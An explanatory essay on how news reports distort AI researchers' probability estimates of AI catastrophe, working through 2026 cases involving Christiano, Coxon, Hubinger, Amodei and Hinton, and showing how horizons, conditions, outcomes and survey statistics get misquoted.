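# How estimates of AI catastrophe by lab staff and researchers are misquoted

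## What a probability of AI catastrophe says, and how a quotation can change it

Some people who build advanced AI systems think AI could kill everyone or slip permanently out of human control, and a number of them have put a probability on it. Journalists, politicians and campaigners repeat these numbers, often in a form the speaker never used. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and had recently joined its nonprofit board, gave a lecture in Toronto. He said that if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could, "we would be looking at something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". Six days later, in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) wrote on the news site Futurism that, according to Christiano, a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a "world-ending" takeover "over the next year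 or so".

Christiano's coin flip applied only to the most reckless scenario. Wilkins left the scenario out and presented the odds as the best available. Christiano also attached no date to the coin flip. The year probably comes from another sentence in the same talk, where he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI stops people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. A takeover, in which AI systems end up running the world in place of people, also need not end the world or even kill anyone. Wilkins printed the full coin-flip sentence two paragraphs later, but a reader who stops at the first paragraph would think Christiano gave people even odds at best of getting through the year, when his one-year figure was 20 percent for a wide set of bad outcomes.

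### The parts of an estimate

A probability of catastrophe means little until the listener knows what would happen, by when, under what condition, how sure the speaker is, and whose view it is. Christiano (2026) gave nearly all of this information in September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He called the figures "all-things-considered", meaning that they already allow for what developers and governments may do about the problem. He added that they were his subjective beliefs and that he did not claim to have a model that produces "precise or stable estimates".

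The period an estimate covers is its horizon. Risk accumulates over time, so the probability over a longer horizon can't be lower than over a shorter one that starts on the same day. If the risk stayed at Christiano's first-year figure of 4%, the risk over three years would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. He gave 15%, so he must expect the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first, averaging just under 6% each. Readers can't work this out if a reporter prints the 15% without the three years. Loosely worded horizons are also easy to confuse. In the September 2026 posts collected in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote "by the end of the decade" and his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", two periods that end about six years apart.

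A conditional estimate applies only if a stated condition is met. Suppose a researcher thinks a takeover has a 50% chance if developers take the fastest route and a 5% chance if they do not, and she puts the chance that they take it at 20%. Her overall probability of a takeover is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. All of these numbers are hers, but a headline will probably quote the 50% without its condition.

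Doing arithmetic with someone else's estimates is also risky when the estimates rest on different conditions. In a podcast published a few days after the lecture, Christiano said that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, within a year unless the industry slows. Dividing the first number by the second gives 30%, but this should not be reported as Christiano's estimate of the chance that superintelligence would take over. The one-third assumes that nobody slows down, while the 10% apparently does not, since he put the risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

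How certain a claim sounds often depends on one verb. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), Christiano wrote in his September statement, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". He chose a strong word, "expect", for losing control and a weak one, "could", for people dying. Someone who gives a probability of 1% can use "could", and so can someone who gives 90%. Changing "could" to "will" would turn a possibility into a forecast.

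A number can also look firmer than its author intended. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has put the risk at 10 to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* printed that remark beside the figure.

The last part is the holder, the person or group whose view it is. Christiano said on the podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the views of OpenAI's board. Constantin's headline accurately calls him an "OpenAI board member", but a hurried reader may well take the view to be the board's. Constantin put the disclaimer directly under the headline, which is about as much as a reporter can do.

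### Extinction, disempowerment, existential catastrophe and p(doom)

People who discuss these risks use several terms for the outcome, each with a different meaning. Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent and severe loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. Existential catastrophe, the broadest term, covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

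Each term includes the one before it, so its probability must be at least as high and will usually be higher. A researcher might give 4% to everyone dying, a further 8% to people living on under AI systems they can never remove, and a further 3% to an unrecoverable collapse with humans still in charge. Her probabilities would then be 4% for extinction, 12% for disempowerment and 15% for existential catastrophe. A journalist who reported the 15% as the chance that AI kills everyone would nearly quadruple her estimate for extinction. Reporting the 4% as her figure for "AI catastrophe" would cut her estimate for existential catastrophe by almost three quarters.

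The ordering rests on the judgement that disempowerment is always an existential catastrophe. Somebody who believes that benevolent AI rulers might give people a very good future could deny this, and for that person the 12% need not be part of the 15%. Some outcomes also don't fit any of the labels neatly. The death of most people, which Christiano mentions, is not extinction, and whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors rebuild.

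P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The term doesn't specify the outcome or the time frame. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, as Axios explained, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. This makes different people's estimates hard to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) places Hinton's 10 to 20% for human extinction next to the 25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave for things going "really, really badly". The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that Amodei is more worried, since things can go really, really badly in many ways that leave people alive.

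### Eleven answers and the headlines they allow

Surveys bring in a further difficulty, because somebody has to boil many answers down to one figure. Suppose that eleven researchers estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and that their answers in percent, from lowest to highest, are:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50, 90

The median is the middle answer in the ordered list, here the sixth, which is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, here 193 divided by 11, or about 17.5%. A threshold share is the share of respondents whose estimate is at or above a given figure. For a threshold of 10%, that is five of the eleven, or 45%.

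An editor could therefore run any of these headlines, and each would be true:

- "Typical researcher puts risk of extinction from AI at 5%"
- "Researchers put risk of extinction from AI at 17.5% on average"
- "45% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI"

The 45% in the third headline is the share of people, five of the eleven, who put the probability of extinction at 10% or more. Without the 10%, the headline would become "45% believe AI will kill us", which is false. Two of the five answered exactly 10%, which means they think survival is nine times as likely as extinction. Only the person who answered 90% thinks extinction is more likely than not, so the share who "believe AI will kill us" is one in eleven, or 9%.

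The mean is more than three times the median because a few high answers pull it up. One answer of 90% accounts for almost half of the 193-point total. Without that respondent, the mean drops to 10.3% and the median stays at 5%. The mean is the natural choice for anyone who considers all eleven people equally likely to be right and wants a single probability from their answers. The median better describes what a typical respondent thinks.

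Threshold shares are the easiest to change, since whoever writes the sentence picks the threshold. People like round numbers, so a small change of wording can add or remove several answers at once. "At least 10%" includes five of the eleven answers, "more than 10%" includes three (27%), and "at least 5%" includes seven (64%). The often repeated claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of extinction is a threshold share, and it goes back to surveys by the research group AI Impacts.

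The same eleven answers can be quoted to reassure readers as well as to alarm them. A writer can accurately say that "most researchers put the risk at 5% or less", because six of them do, but not that "most researchers dismiss the risk", because only two answered zero.

### Six changes a report can make

From here on, "misquotation" means a report that changes an estimate's outcome, time horizon, condition, certainty or statistic, or who holds it. The examples below are invented. Half make the original more alarming and half make it less so.

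| Change | Original | Altered report | Effect on alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "There is a 10% chance that we permanently lose control of AI." | "Researcher sees 10% chance that AI kills everyone" | Raises it |
| Horizon | "I'd say 5% within ten years." | "Researcher sees 5% risk by 2100" | Lowers it |
| Condition | "If governments do nothing at all, 30%." | "Researcher sees 30% risk of catastrophe" | Raises it |
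| Certainty | "This will probably end in disaster." | "Researcher says disaster cannot be ruled out" | Lowers it |
| Holder | "My own guess is 15%," from an engineer at an AI company | "AI company puts risk at 15%" | Raises it |
| Statistic | "The median answer was 5%." | "Only 5% of researchers expect catastrophe" | Lowers it |

Several of the altered versions keep the original number. Such errors survive partly because someone who checks the "30%" against a transcript will find that number there.

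### Misquotation, fair paraphrase and selective quotation

Rewording an estimate does no harm in itself. Constantin's headline turned "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" into "about 10%", which is a fair paraphrase because the outcome, the time horizon and the person giving the estimate stay the same. It is a little firmer than the original, since Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude. Measured by ratios, the halfway point between 1% and 10% is just above 3%, so even his September figure of 4% would count as more like 10%. On the podcast, though, he pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, so his estimate had probably risen since September, and few readers will have been misled.

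Another line from the Toronto lecture was reported less accurately. Christiano said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This ranks causes of death without giving a probability or a deadline, and the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below a half. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, opened her Newsweek story with the whole sentence. Her headline changed "most people in this room" to "you", which is a minor liberty, though a reader of eighty-five may be more likely to die of something else. Wilkins misquoted the sentence by adding a time frame, writing that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months".

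Selective quotation is harder to judge, since every word can be genuine. In a 2023 podcast, Christiano gave two figures. One was something like a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The other, which Fortune (2023) quoted, was "up to a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after" AI systems reach human level. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) gives the larger figure in its headline and the smaller one in the summary underneath. A headline using the 10% figure from the same interview would have been no less accurate. The headline also omits that Christiano was counting from the arrival of human-level AI, which brings it closer to misquotation.

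TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* credits Business Insider for the story. Its headline attributes the 50% estimate to "one of ChatGPT's creators", although Christiano had by then left OpenAI to run the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

One can test such a quotation by asking what question readers will think the speaker was answering, and whether the speaker would have given that answer to it. Someone who sees "50%" and "doom for humanity" will probably think the question was how likely AI is to kill everyone. Christiano's only figure about mass death in those reports was a 10 to 20% chance that AI would kill "many or most" people, rather than everyone.

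## The September 2026 posts by Anthropic staff and how they were reported

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had researched pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In seven posts he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

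Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon within hours, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, added a probability. Reporters quoted both men over the next two days. Some attributed Hubinger's probability to Coxon or Coxon's deadline to Hubinger, and others softened both men's statements.

### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Most of the headlines about Coxon come from one post in the thread, where he wrote that "the people building AI" believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and then "express fear privately".

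Coxon wrote of extinction by the end of the decade (the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts), but gave no probability. Strictly speaking, he was reporting other people's beliefs, although he clearly shares the fear, since he wrote in the same post that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of the posts. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his own estimate of the risk, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem.

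Hubinger used "we" when he wrote that AI could kill everyone, but "I" when he put the risk at ">10%", so he attributed the belief to a group and the figure only to himself. The figure is a minimum, and someone who thinks the risk is 11% or 40% could also write ">10%". His estimate covers the period up to September 2036.

He soon wrote in a follow-up, "The risk from present models is low", according to a Sky News report on the website of the British radio station Gaydio. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. That process, he warned, was going "faster than we thought". A reader who missed the follow-up might think that the one in ten chance of AI killing everyone referred to current chatbots.

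Coxon made much the same distinction on CNN the next evening. He told Anderson Cooper that he is scared by the idea of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent", not by what the models can do now. He also spoke to Axios that day, and in its *Scoop* (2026) he calls the word doom "kind of silly" and says that serious industry leaders are on record that they "expect the potential for human extinction". A reporter could turn that awkward phrase into a prediction by cutting "the potential for".

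### Other researchers who joined in

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, also posted a thread, saying at the top that he was writing in a personal capacity. "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", he wrote, and he thought this could happen "in the next few years". He gave no probability. The words in parentheses extend the claim well beyond extinction, presumably to include permanent disempowerment, although he did not say so. He thought that senior staff tend to be more worried than junior staff, and that companies keep developing AI because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win.

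Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". She was replying to his opening post, about racing and gambling with lives, not to the one about killing us all, so the view she called common had no stated outcome or date. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet, but he also gave no date.

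Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity for "a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive". The 1% is an increase in the chance of survival, so readers can't infer from it how high he thinks that chance is.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was the most careful of the group. "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction", he wrote. He saw a number of ways AI could go badly and thought that, at the current pace, humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a path between them. Zeteo nevertheless included him in a list headed "9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". The headline roughly fits Coxon, but not Wolfe, who declined to estimate extinction, or Wang, who mentioned neither deaths nor dates. Zeteo reproduced their posts underneath, so readers could check the headline against them.

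Another 10% estimate appeared three weeks later, from Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind. He was not replying to Coxon. He had recorded a video for a project by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which current and former lab employees explain their worries to the public. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Reuters gave no time horizon, so his estimate may not match Hubinger's, which covered a decade. If Nanda had a much longer period in mind, he would be less worried than Hubinger.

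### The decade that became 2030

The reports compared below are selected cases, so they can't show how common errors were in the coverage overall. Some come from minor sites and matter only as examples. A wrong headline may not be the reporter's fault, because at many publications an editor writes it.

The simplest change was to shorten Hubinger's time horizon. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted his post correctly but a few lines later called the figure "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". The date is wrong, probably because she read "the next decade" as "this decade". She was arguing that such numbers are hunches, so she had no obvious reason to inflate this one. Her "will" is harmless, because "a 10% chance that AI will" is the normal way to state the probability of an event. The same date error appears in the summary of paddo's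 post, which puts extinction "at over 10% this decade".

This changes the estimate substantially. If the risk over ten years is exactly 10%, Hubinger's floor, and is the same every year, then the risk is about 3.4% up to the end of 2029 and about 4.4% up to the end of 2030. A reader who believed "10% by 2030" and assumed the same yearly risk afterwards would arrive at about 27% by September 2036.

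The even spread is an assumption. Hubinger thinks self-improving AI is coming sooner than expected, and he set no upper limit, so he may well put more than 10% on the years before 2030. But he did not say so, and a reporter who wants a figure for 2030 has to ask him for one.

"By 2030" is a fair paraphrase of Coxon's own deadline, "by the end of the decade", but it becomes misleading when combined with Hubinger's number. Alex Chen (2026) combines them in the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, written for a small site called Auton AI News. The headline attributes to Coxon a probability he never stated, with a date that Hubinger, who did state the probability, never used. Chen's list of key points, just below the headline, correctly attributes the end-of-the-decade deadline to Coxon and the 10% to Hubinger, and gives Hubinger's horizon as the next decade.

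### Who holds the view

*Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Aaron Leong, 2026) also merged the two men, but in the other direction, by attaching Hubinger's horizon to Coxon's resignation. The headline describes neither man. Coxon quit, but he worked on pretraining and spoke of the end of the decade, while Hubinger, the safety researcher with the ten-year horizon, stayed. The wrong job title matters a little, because readers will probably give more weight to a resignation by someone who studied the danger. The later date, however, makes Coxon's warning seem less urgent than it was.

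Emily Forlini's Fortune column, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), makes a subtler change. The text quotes Coxon correctly, and the headline isn't very unfair to him, since he plainly agrees with the claim. But the headline presents the claim as one former employee's belief, leaving out that he told the public it is what the people building AI believe.

Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" could mean all of them, most of them or the ones he knows. Turner wrote "many", and neither gave a count. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* quotes Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, who also gave no count but considers such views common at Anthropic ("at least a large minority"), less common at OpenAI and "not that common" at other labs.

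Axios opened its first report with three Anthropic researchers, Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade". The sentence is defensible because "could" claims only that something is possible, but it suggests closer agreement on timing than the posts contain. The three had used different horizons: the end of the decade, the next decade and the next few years. Hubinger had just called Coxon correct, and anyone who sees more than a 10% risk over ten years would presumably grant that it could happen within four. Marks's "next few years" also points to this decade on most readings. Axios printed all three posts directly below the sentence and told readers that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat".

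Other writers did not always pass that context on. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) retells the Axios report but changes "destroy humans" to "kill everyone on Earth", which no longer covers Marks's "similarly bad outcomes". The headline also puts Hubinger's words, "Could kill all humans!", next to Coxon's deadline. The word "whistleblowers" is doubtful too, because two of the three still worked at Anthropic and, as the reporter Ian Krietzberg pointed out in Forlini's column, Coxon had not revealed any non-public information about either company's practices.

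The boldest misattribution is in the title of an essay by the writer Cal Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which attributes the views of individuals to the company. The essay itself quotes Hubinger's post accurately. But Hubinger wrote "I personally", Marks wrote that he was not speaking for his employer, and Coxon had left. The title also calls a warning a threat, although a threat announces something the speaker intends or is prepared to do. Newport may have meant the title as a provocation, and his readers could see the original a few lines down, but someone who saw only the title in a feed would believe that the company had made an official statement.

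Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". paddo quotes that sentence, but paddo's title drops this qualification too, calling Amodei "the CEO Who Agreed With It". In the quoted sentence, Amodei leaves room for disagreement and does not say whether he accepts Coxon's deadline or Hubinger's figure.

### Words inside quotation marks

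Harriet Williamson's article for Novara Media, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (2026), is accurate, but its headline puts quotation marks around a phrase that nobody in the article says. The phrase combines Coxon's "could kill us all" with Hubinger's "within the next decade". Because the headline refers to Coxon, the researcher who quit, it attributes to him a timeline several years longer than his own and makes him sound slightly calmer than he was.

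Williamson's text is weak in one place, where she writes that Turner said he left DeepMind "over similar concerns" and then refers to "the resignations". In the post she quotes, Turner says only that he left in June and that Coxon is right. He may have explained his reasons elsewhere, but he doesn't give them in that post.

The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, has a milder case of the same problem. Most readers will recognise "by decade-end" as headline language rather than the wording of a post on X, but the headline also omits the word "all", so it could describe a danger to only some of us rather than extinction. The story's summary corrects this by quoting Hubinger on killing "all humans", and it gives his figure and time horizon correctly.

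### Outcomes and conditions

The day after Coxon's thread, Christiano published a statement on joining OpenAI's board. His warning in it that "most people could die" depends on both developers building superintelligence without more robust alignment and humanity then losing control of it.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the researcher's words about most people dying but leaves out both of the "if"s. The headline turns the death of most people into extinction. Semafor did quote him on the "meaningful risk" of losing control, so the article partly conveys the first half of his reasoning. From his full statement, a careful reader could also work out that mass death by the route he described can't be more likely than the loss of control that leads to it, which he put at 15% over three years.

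Beatrice Nolan (2026) similarly left out part of the outcome Marks described. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, she ended her quotation at "human extinction", just before "(or similarly bad outcomes)". The words she printed are all his, but her readers will think he was talking about extinction alone, which is a stronger claim about what AI developers believe. She did keep his note that he was writing in a personal capacity, which others dropped.

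Leanne Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, instead added a condition. In the summary of her story for the San Francisco site SFist, Hubinger's 10% applies "without proper safeguards". His post contains no such condition. The natural reading is that his figure is an overall estimate that already allows for the safeguards he expects people to adopt, in which case his figure for a world without them would be higher. The added words, which probably seemed like a harmless clarification, make the estimate more comforting because a reader will assume that proper safeguards would bring the risk well below 10%. Maxwell also dropped the "more than", although she reported that he considers the current risk low.

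### "A 10% chance that AI could"

Hubinger wrote one sentence with "could" and another with a number, and many reporters combined them. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) is typical, as is the opening line of the Sky News report on Gaydio. Reuters used the same construction for Nanda, with "at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction".

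Taken literally, "a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone" means a 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 15% chance that AI becomes able to do this within ten years, and a 40% chance that it does so once it is able. Her probability of extinction is 15% × 40%, or 6%. A reporter could correctly write that she sees a 15% chance that AI could kill everyone, but changing "could" to "will" would make the statement false.

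The "could" in the CBS headline hardly matters in Hubinger's case. People often double up on such words, as in "it might possibly rain", and most readers will take the headline to mean that extinction has a probability above 10%, which is what he meant. Fox LA's headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, has no "could", though the text below it does, and probably no one noticed the difference.

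The difference between what AI could do and what it will do matters a lot for some estimates. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the November podcast, described the superintelligence to which Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance as "powerful enough to overthrow the government" (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). That is an estimate of what AI will be able to do, and Christiano put the chance of an actual takeover at only about 10%. A reporter used to ignoring the word "could" might report the 1 in 3 as the chance that AI overthrows the government, which would more than triple his estimate of a takeover.

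That week, Hinton said on the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance of extinction. Semafor quoted him exactly, but Zeteo shortened the phrase to a reasonable estimate. With the double negative, Hinton was more guarded about the number, which somebody else had proposed. The shorter version misrepresents his view only slightly, since his own range is 10 to 20%.

### Softer versions

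In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) describes Coxon as warning that "some" people working on AI believe it "could threaten human life by the end of the decade". Huamani gets the time horizon right but changes "the people building AI" to only some of them. She also changes a danger that could kill everyone to one that could "threaten human life", a phrase that also fits much smaller dangers, such as drunk driving and heatwaves.

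She may have written "some" out of caution, since a reporter can't check what everyone in an industry believes. But she should have expressed that caution in her own voice, for example by writing that Coxon offered no evidence for so broad a claim. By writing that he warned about "some", she attributed to him a weaker claim than the one he made. Fortune (2026) ran the same sentence on 10 September, the day it published Forlini's column. Its readers could read on one page that Coxon thinks AI could kill us all by 2030, and on another that some people think it could threaten human life.

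Axios's coverage showed a similar spread within a day. Its explainer on how AI might kill people opens with researchers acknowledging "a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity" in the next decade. That is Hubinger's time horizon, correctly reported, but a one-in-a-million chance is also non-zero, so the phrase turns an estimate that many people found shocking into something almost nobody would deny. On the same morning, Axios readers could also find the line about AI destroying humans this decade. Since one newsroom both raised and lowered the alarm using the same few posts, haste is a more likely explanation than a wish to push readers either way.

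Software wrote at least one of the softer versions. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its summary is labelled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. According to the summary, Coxon feared systems that "could threaten humanity", and Anthropic's alignment lead "echoed concerns" and admitted that the company lacks a clear solution. None of this is false, but the entry omits the deadline, the 10% and the deaths. An official who relied on it would not learn that a senior employee had given a probability of extinction.

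### The wordings side by side

The last column gives the effect on the reported claim as a whole. Where two changes have conflicting effects, the entry gives the one readers are more likely to notice.

| Change | Original | Report | Effect on alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Hubinger: ">10% within the next decade" | Shendruk: more than 10% "by 2030" | Raises it |
| Holder and horizon | Hubinger: the same figure | Chen, headline: 10% "by 2030", from Coxon | Raises it |
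| Holder and horizon | Coxon: "by the end of the decade" | Leong, headline: a safety researcher who quit warns of 2036 | Lowers it |
| Horizon | Coxon, Hubinger and Marks: three different periods | Axios: all three warn of "this decade" | Raises it slightly |
| Holder | Wolfe: no known probability for "literal extinction" | Zeteo, headline: one of nine experts warning of death "very soon" | Raises it |
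| Holder | Hubinger: "I personally think" | Newport, title: "Anthropic Just Threatened" | Raises it |
| Quotation | Coxon: "by the end of the decade" | Williamson, headline: "within a decade", in quotation marks | Lowers it slightly |
| Outcome | Marks: extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)" | Nolan: extinction | Raises it |
| Outcome and condition | Christiano: "most people could die" if humanity loses control | Semafor: the same words without the "if", under a headline about extinction | Raises it |
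| Condition | Hubinger: no condition | Maxwell: 10% "without proper safeguards" | Lowers it |
| Certainty | Hubinger: ">10%" | Axios: "non-zero" | Lowers it |
| Holder and outcome | Coxon: "the people building AI" believe it "could kill us all" | Huamani: "some" believe it "could threaten human life" | Lowers it |

### Reports that kept the details

Many reporters got it right, often under the same time pressure. The Sky News report on Gaydio has the spliced "could" in its first line, but its second sentence gives Hubinger's view that the risk from present models is low and explains what worries him. By then, British politicians were using the figure. On the Wednesday, the former minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to call for a multinational treaty on AI, and cited Hubinger's comments.

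NDTV quoted the post in full and noted that the figure is "Hubinger's own estimate", not an official Anthropic one. It also reported the follow-up about current models. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* also kept the "greater than" and the ten-year horizon.

Axios published the neatest version two days after its line about destruction this decade, reporting that Hubinger himself puts "the odds of human extinction within the next decade" at "over 10%". The sentence is no longer than the inaccurate ones, but it names the person, the outcome and the period, gives 10% as a lower bound, and omits the unnecessary "could".

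## Earlier figures from lab leaders and former employees

In September 2026, reporters often quoted Hubinger's ">10%" alongside older estimates from better-known people. Some of those estimates dated from 2023, and other writers had since changed the outcome or deadline attached to them.

### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei's usual range of 10 to 25% seems to go back to a 2023 episode of The Logan Bartlett Show, *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*. The producers titled one part of the conversation "Probability of AI Catastrophe" and the next "Misuse of AI". A catastrophe can fall well short of extinction, particularly if people cause it by misusing AI.

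By February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) was presenting the range as the chance of a worse outcome, that AI "could destroy humanity". A later column in the same series, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), said the "very makers of AI" put the chance that it "wipes away our species" at 1 in 10, or perhaps 1 in 5. Of the makers in that column, only Amodei and Elon Musk ("as high as 20%") had given a number. A third number, about 10%, came from Lex Fridman, a researcher better known for his podcast. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told Fridman that the risk was "pretty high", but he gave no figure and described himself as optimistic. The columnists also rounded the top of Amodei's range down from 1 in 4 to 1 in 5.

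Amodei answered the question again on 17 September 2025, when Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington. Amodei replied, "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Readers will naturally attach that meaning to the 25%, although Amodei had objected to the term and chosen his own words.

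His two probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for middling futures, so he was probably splitting the future roughly in two. Extinction would then account for some part of the 25%, but he did not say how much. If the 25% were an estimate of extinction alone, he would have to believe that things go really, really well whenever humanity survives, even under a permanent dictatorship.

TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* applies the 25% more broadly, to threats to "societal systems" and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. That is probably close to what Amodei meant, though the writer supplied the list. Windows Central, another technology site, both understated and overstated the remark. Its title turned the 25% into the chance that AI threatens jobs, while its text called it the chance of "AI dooming us all". Amodei has warned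 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, but that is a separate forecast.

The older range is also still quoted. In 2026 *Dario Amodei's full picture*, from the newsletter The AI Corner, gave 10 to 25% as "civilization's odds of collapse". Collapse is closer to "catastrophe" than extinction is, but the writer put the range in the present tense when it was about three years old.

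Amodei's latest public number appears to be the 25% he gave in Washington. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether society has the maturity to wield the power AI is about to give it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as a warning of "civilization-level damage absent smart, speedy intervention", which keeps both the broader outcome and the condition.

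### Hinton's two estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has given two different estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Most reporters use the lower one, 10 to 20%. He gave the higher one in a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, where he said he thought the risk was "more than 50 percent".

The two numbers are compatible. Hinton's estimate is above 50% when he relies only on his own reasoning, and 10 to 20% when he also gives weight to the opinions of other people, who on the whole must be less worried. A reporter who wants his final judgement should use the lower range.

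*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prints only the higher figure. The editors note that he was speaking of his personal estimates, but readers who have never heard of the 10 to 20% figure won't know that the note is meant to exclude it. The editors also inserted "of the existential threat" in brackets after "the risk", so even this version isn't clearly an estimate of extinction.

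Sources give different time horizons for the lower range. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, give it as the chance of extinction within three decades. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, keeps a public list of such estimates. One version, *List of p(doom) values*, labels Hinton's entry "chance of extinction in the next 30 years if unregulated". In another, PauseAI attributes to him the claim that AI could wipe out humanity in the next 20 years, with no mention of regulation.

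Hinton may have said both things on different occasions, but they are not interchangeable. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 to 20% risk over 30 years means only about 7 to 14% over the first 20. Dropping "if unregulated" matters more, because it turns an estimate that assumes no AI regulation into a forecast of what will actually happen.

His position seems to have changed little since. In September 2026 he was still calling 10% "not unreasonable".

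### Kokotajlo's 70%

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress and left in April 2024. He was already using his best-known figure while he worked there. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes his 2023 statement that "AI doom is 70% likely". He added that people who put it below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". He did not define doom there.

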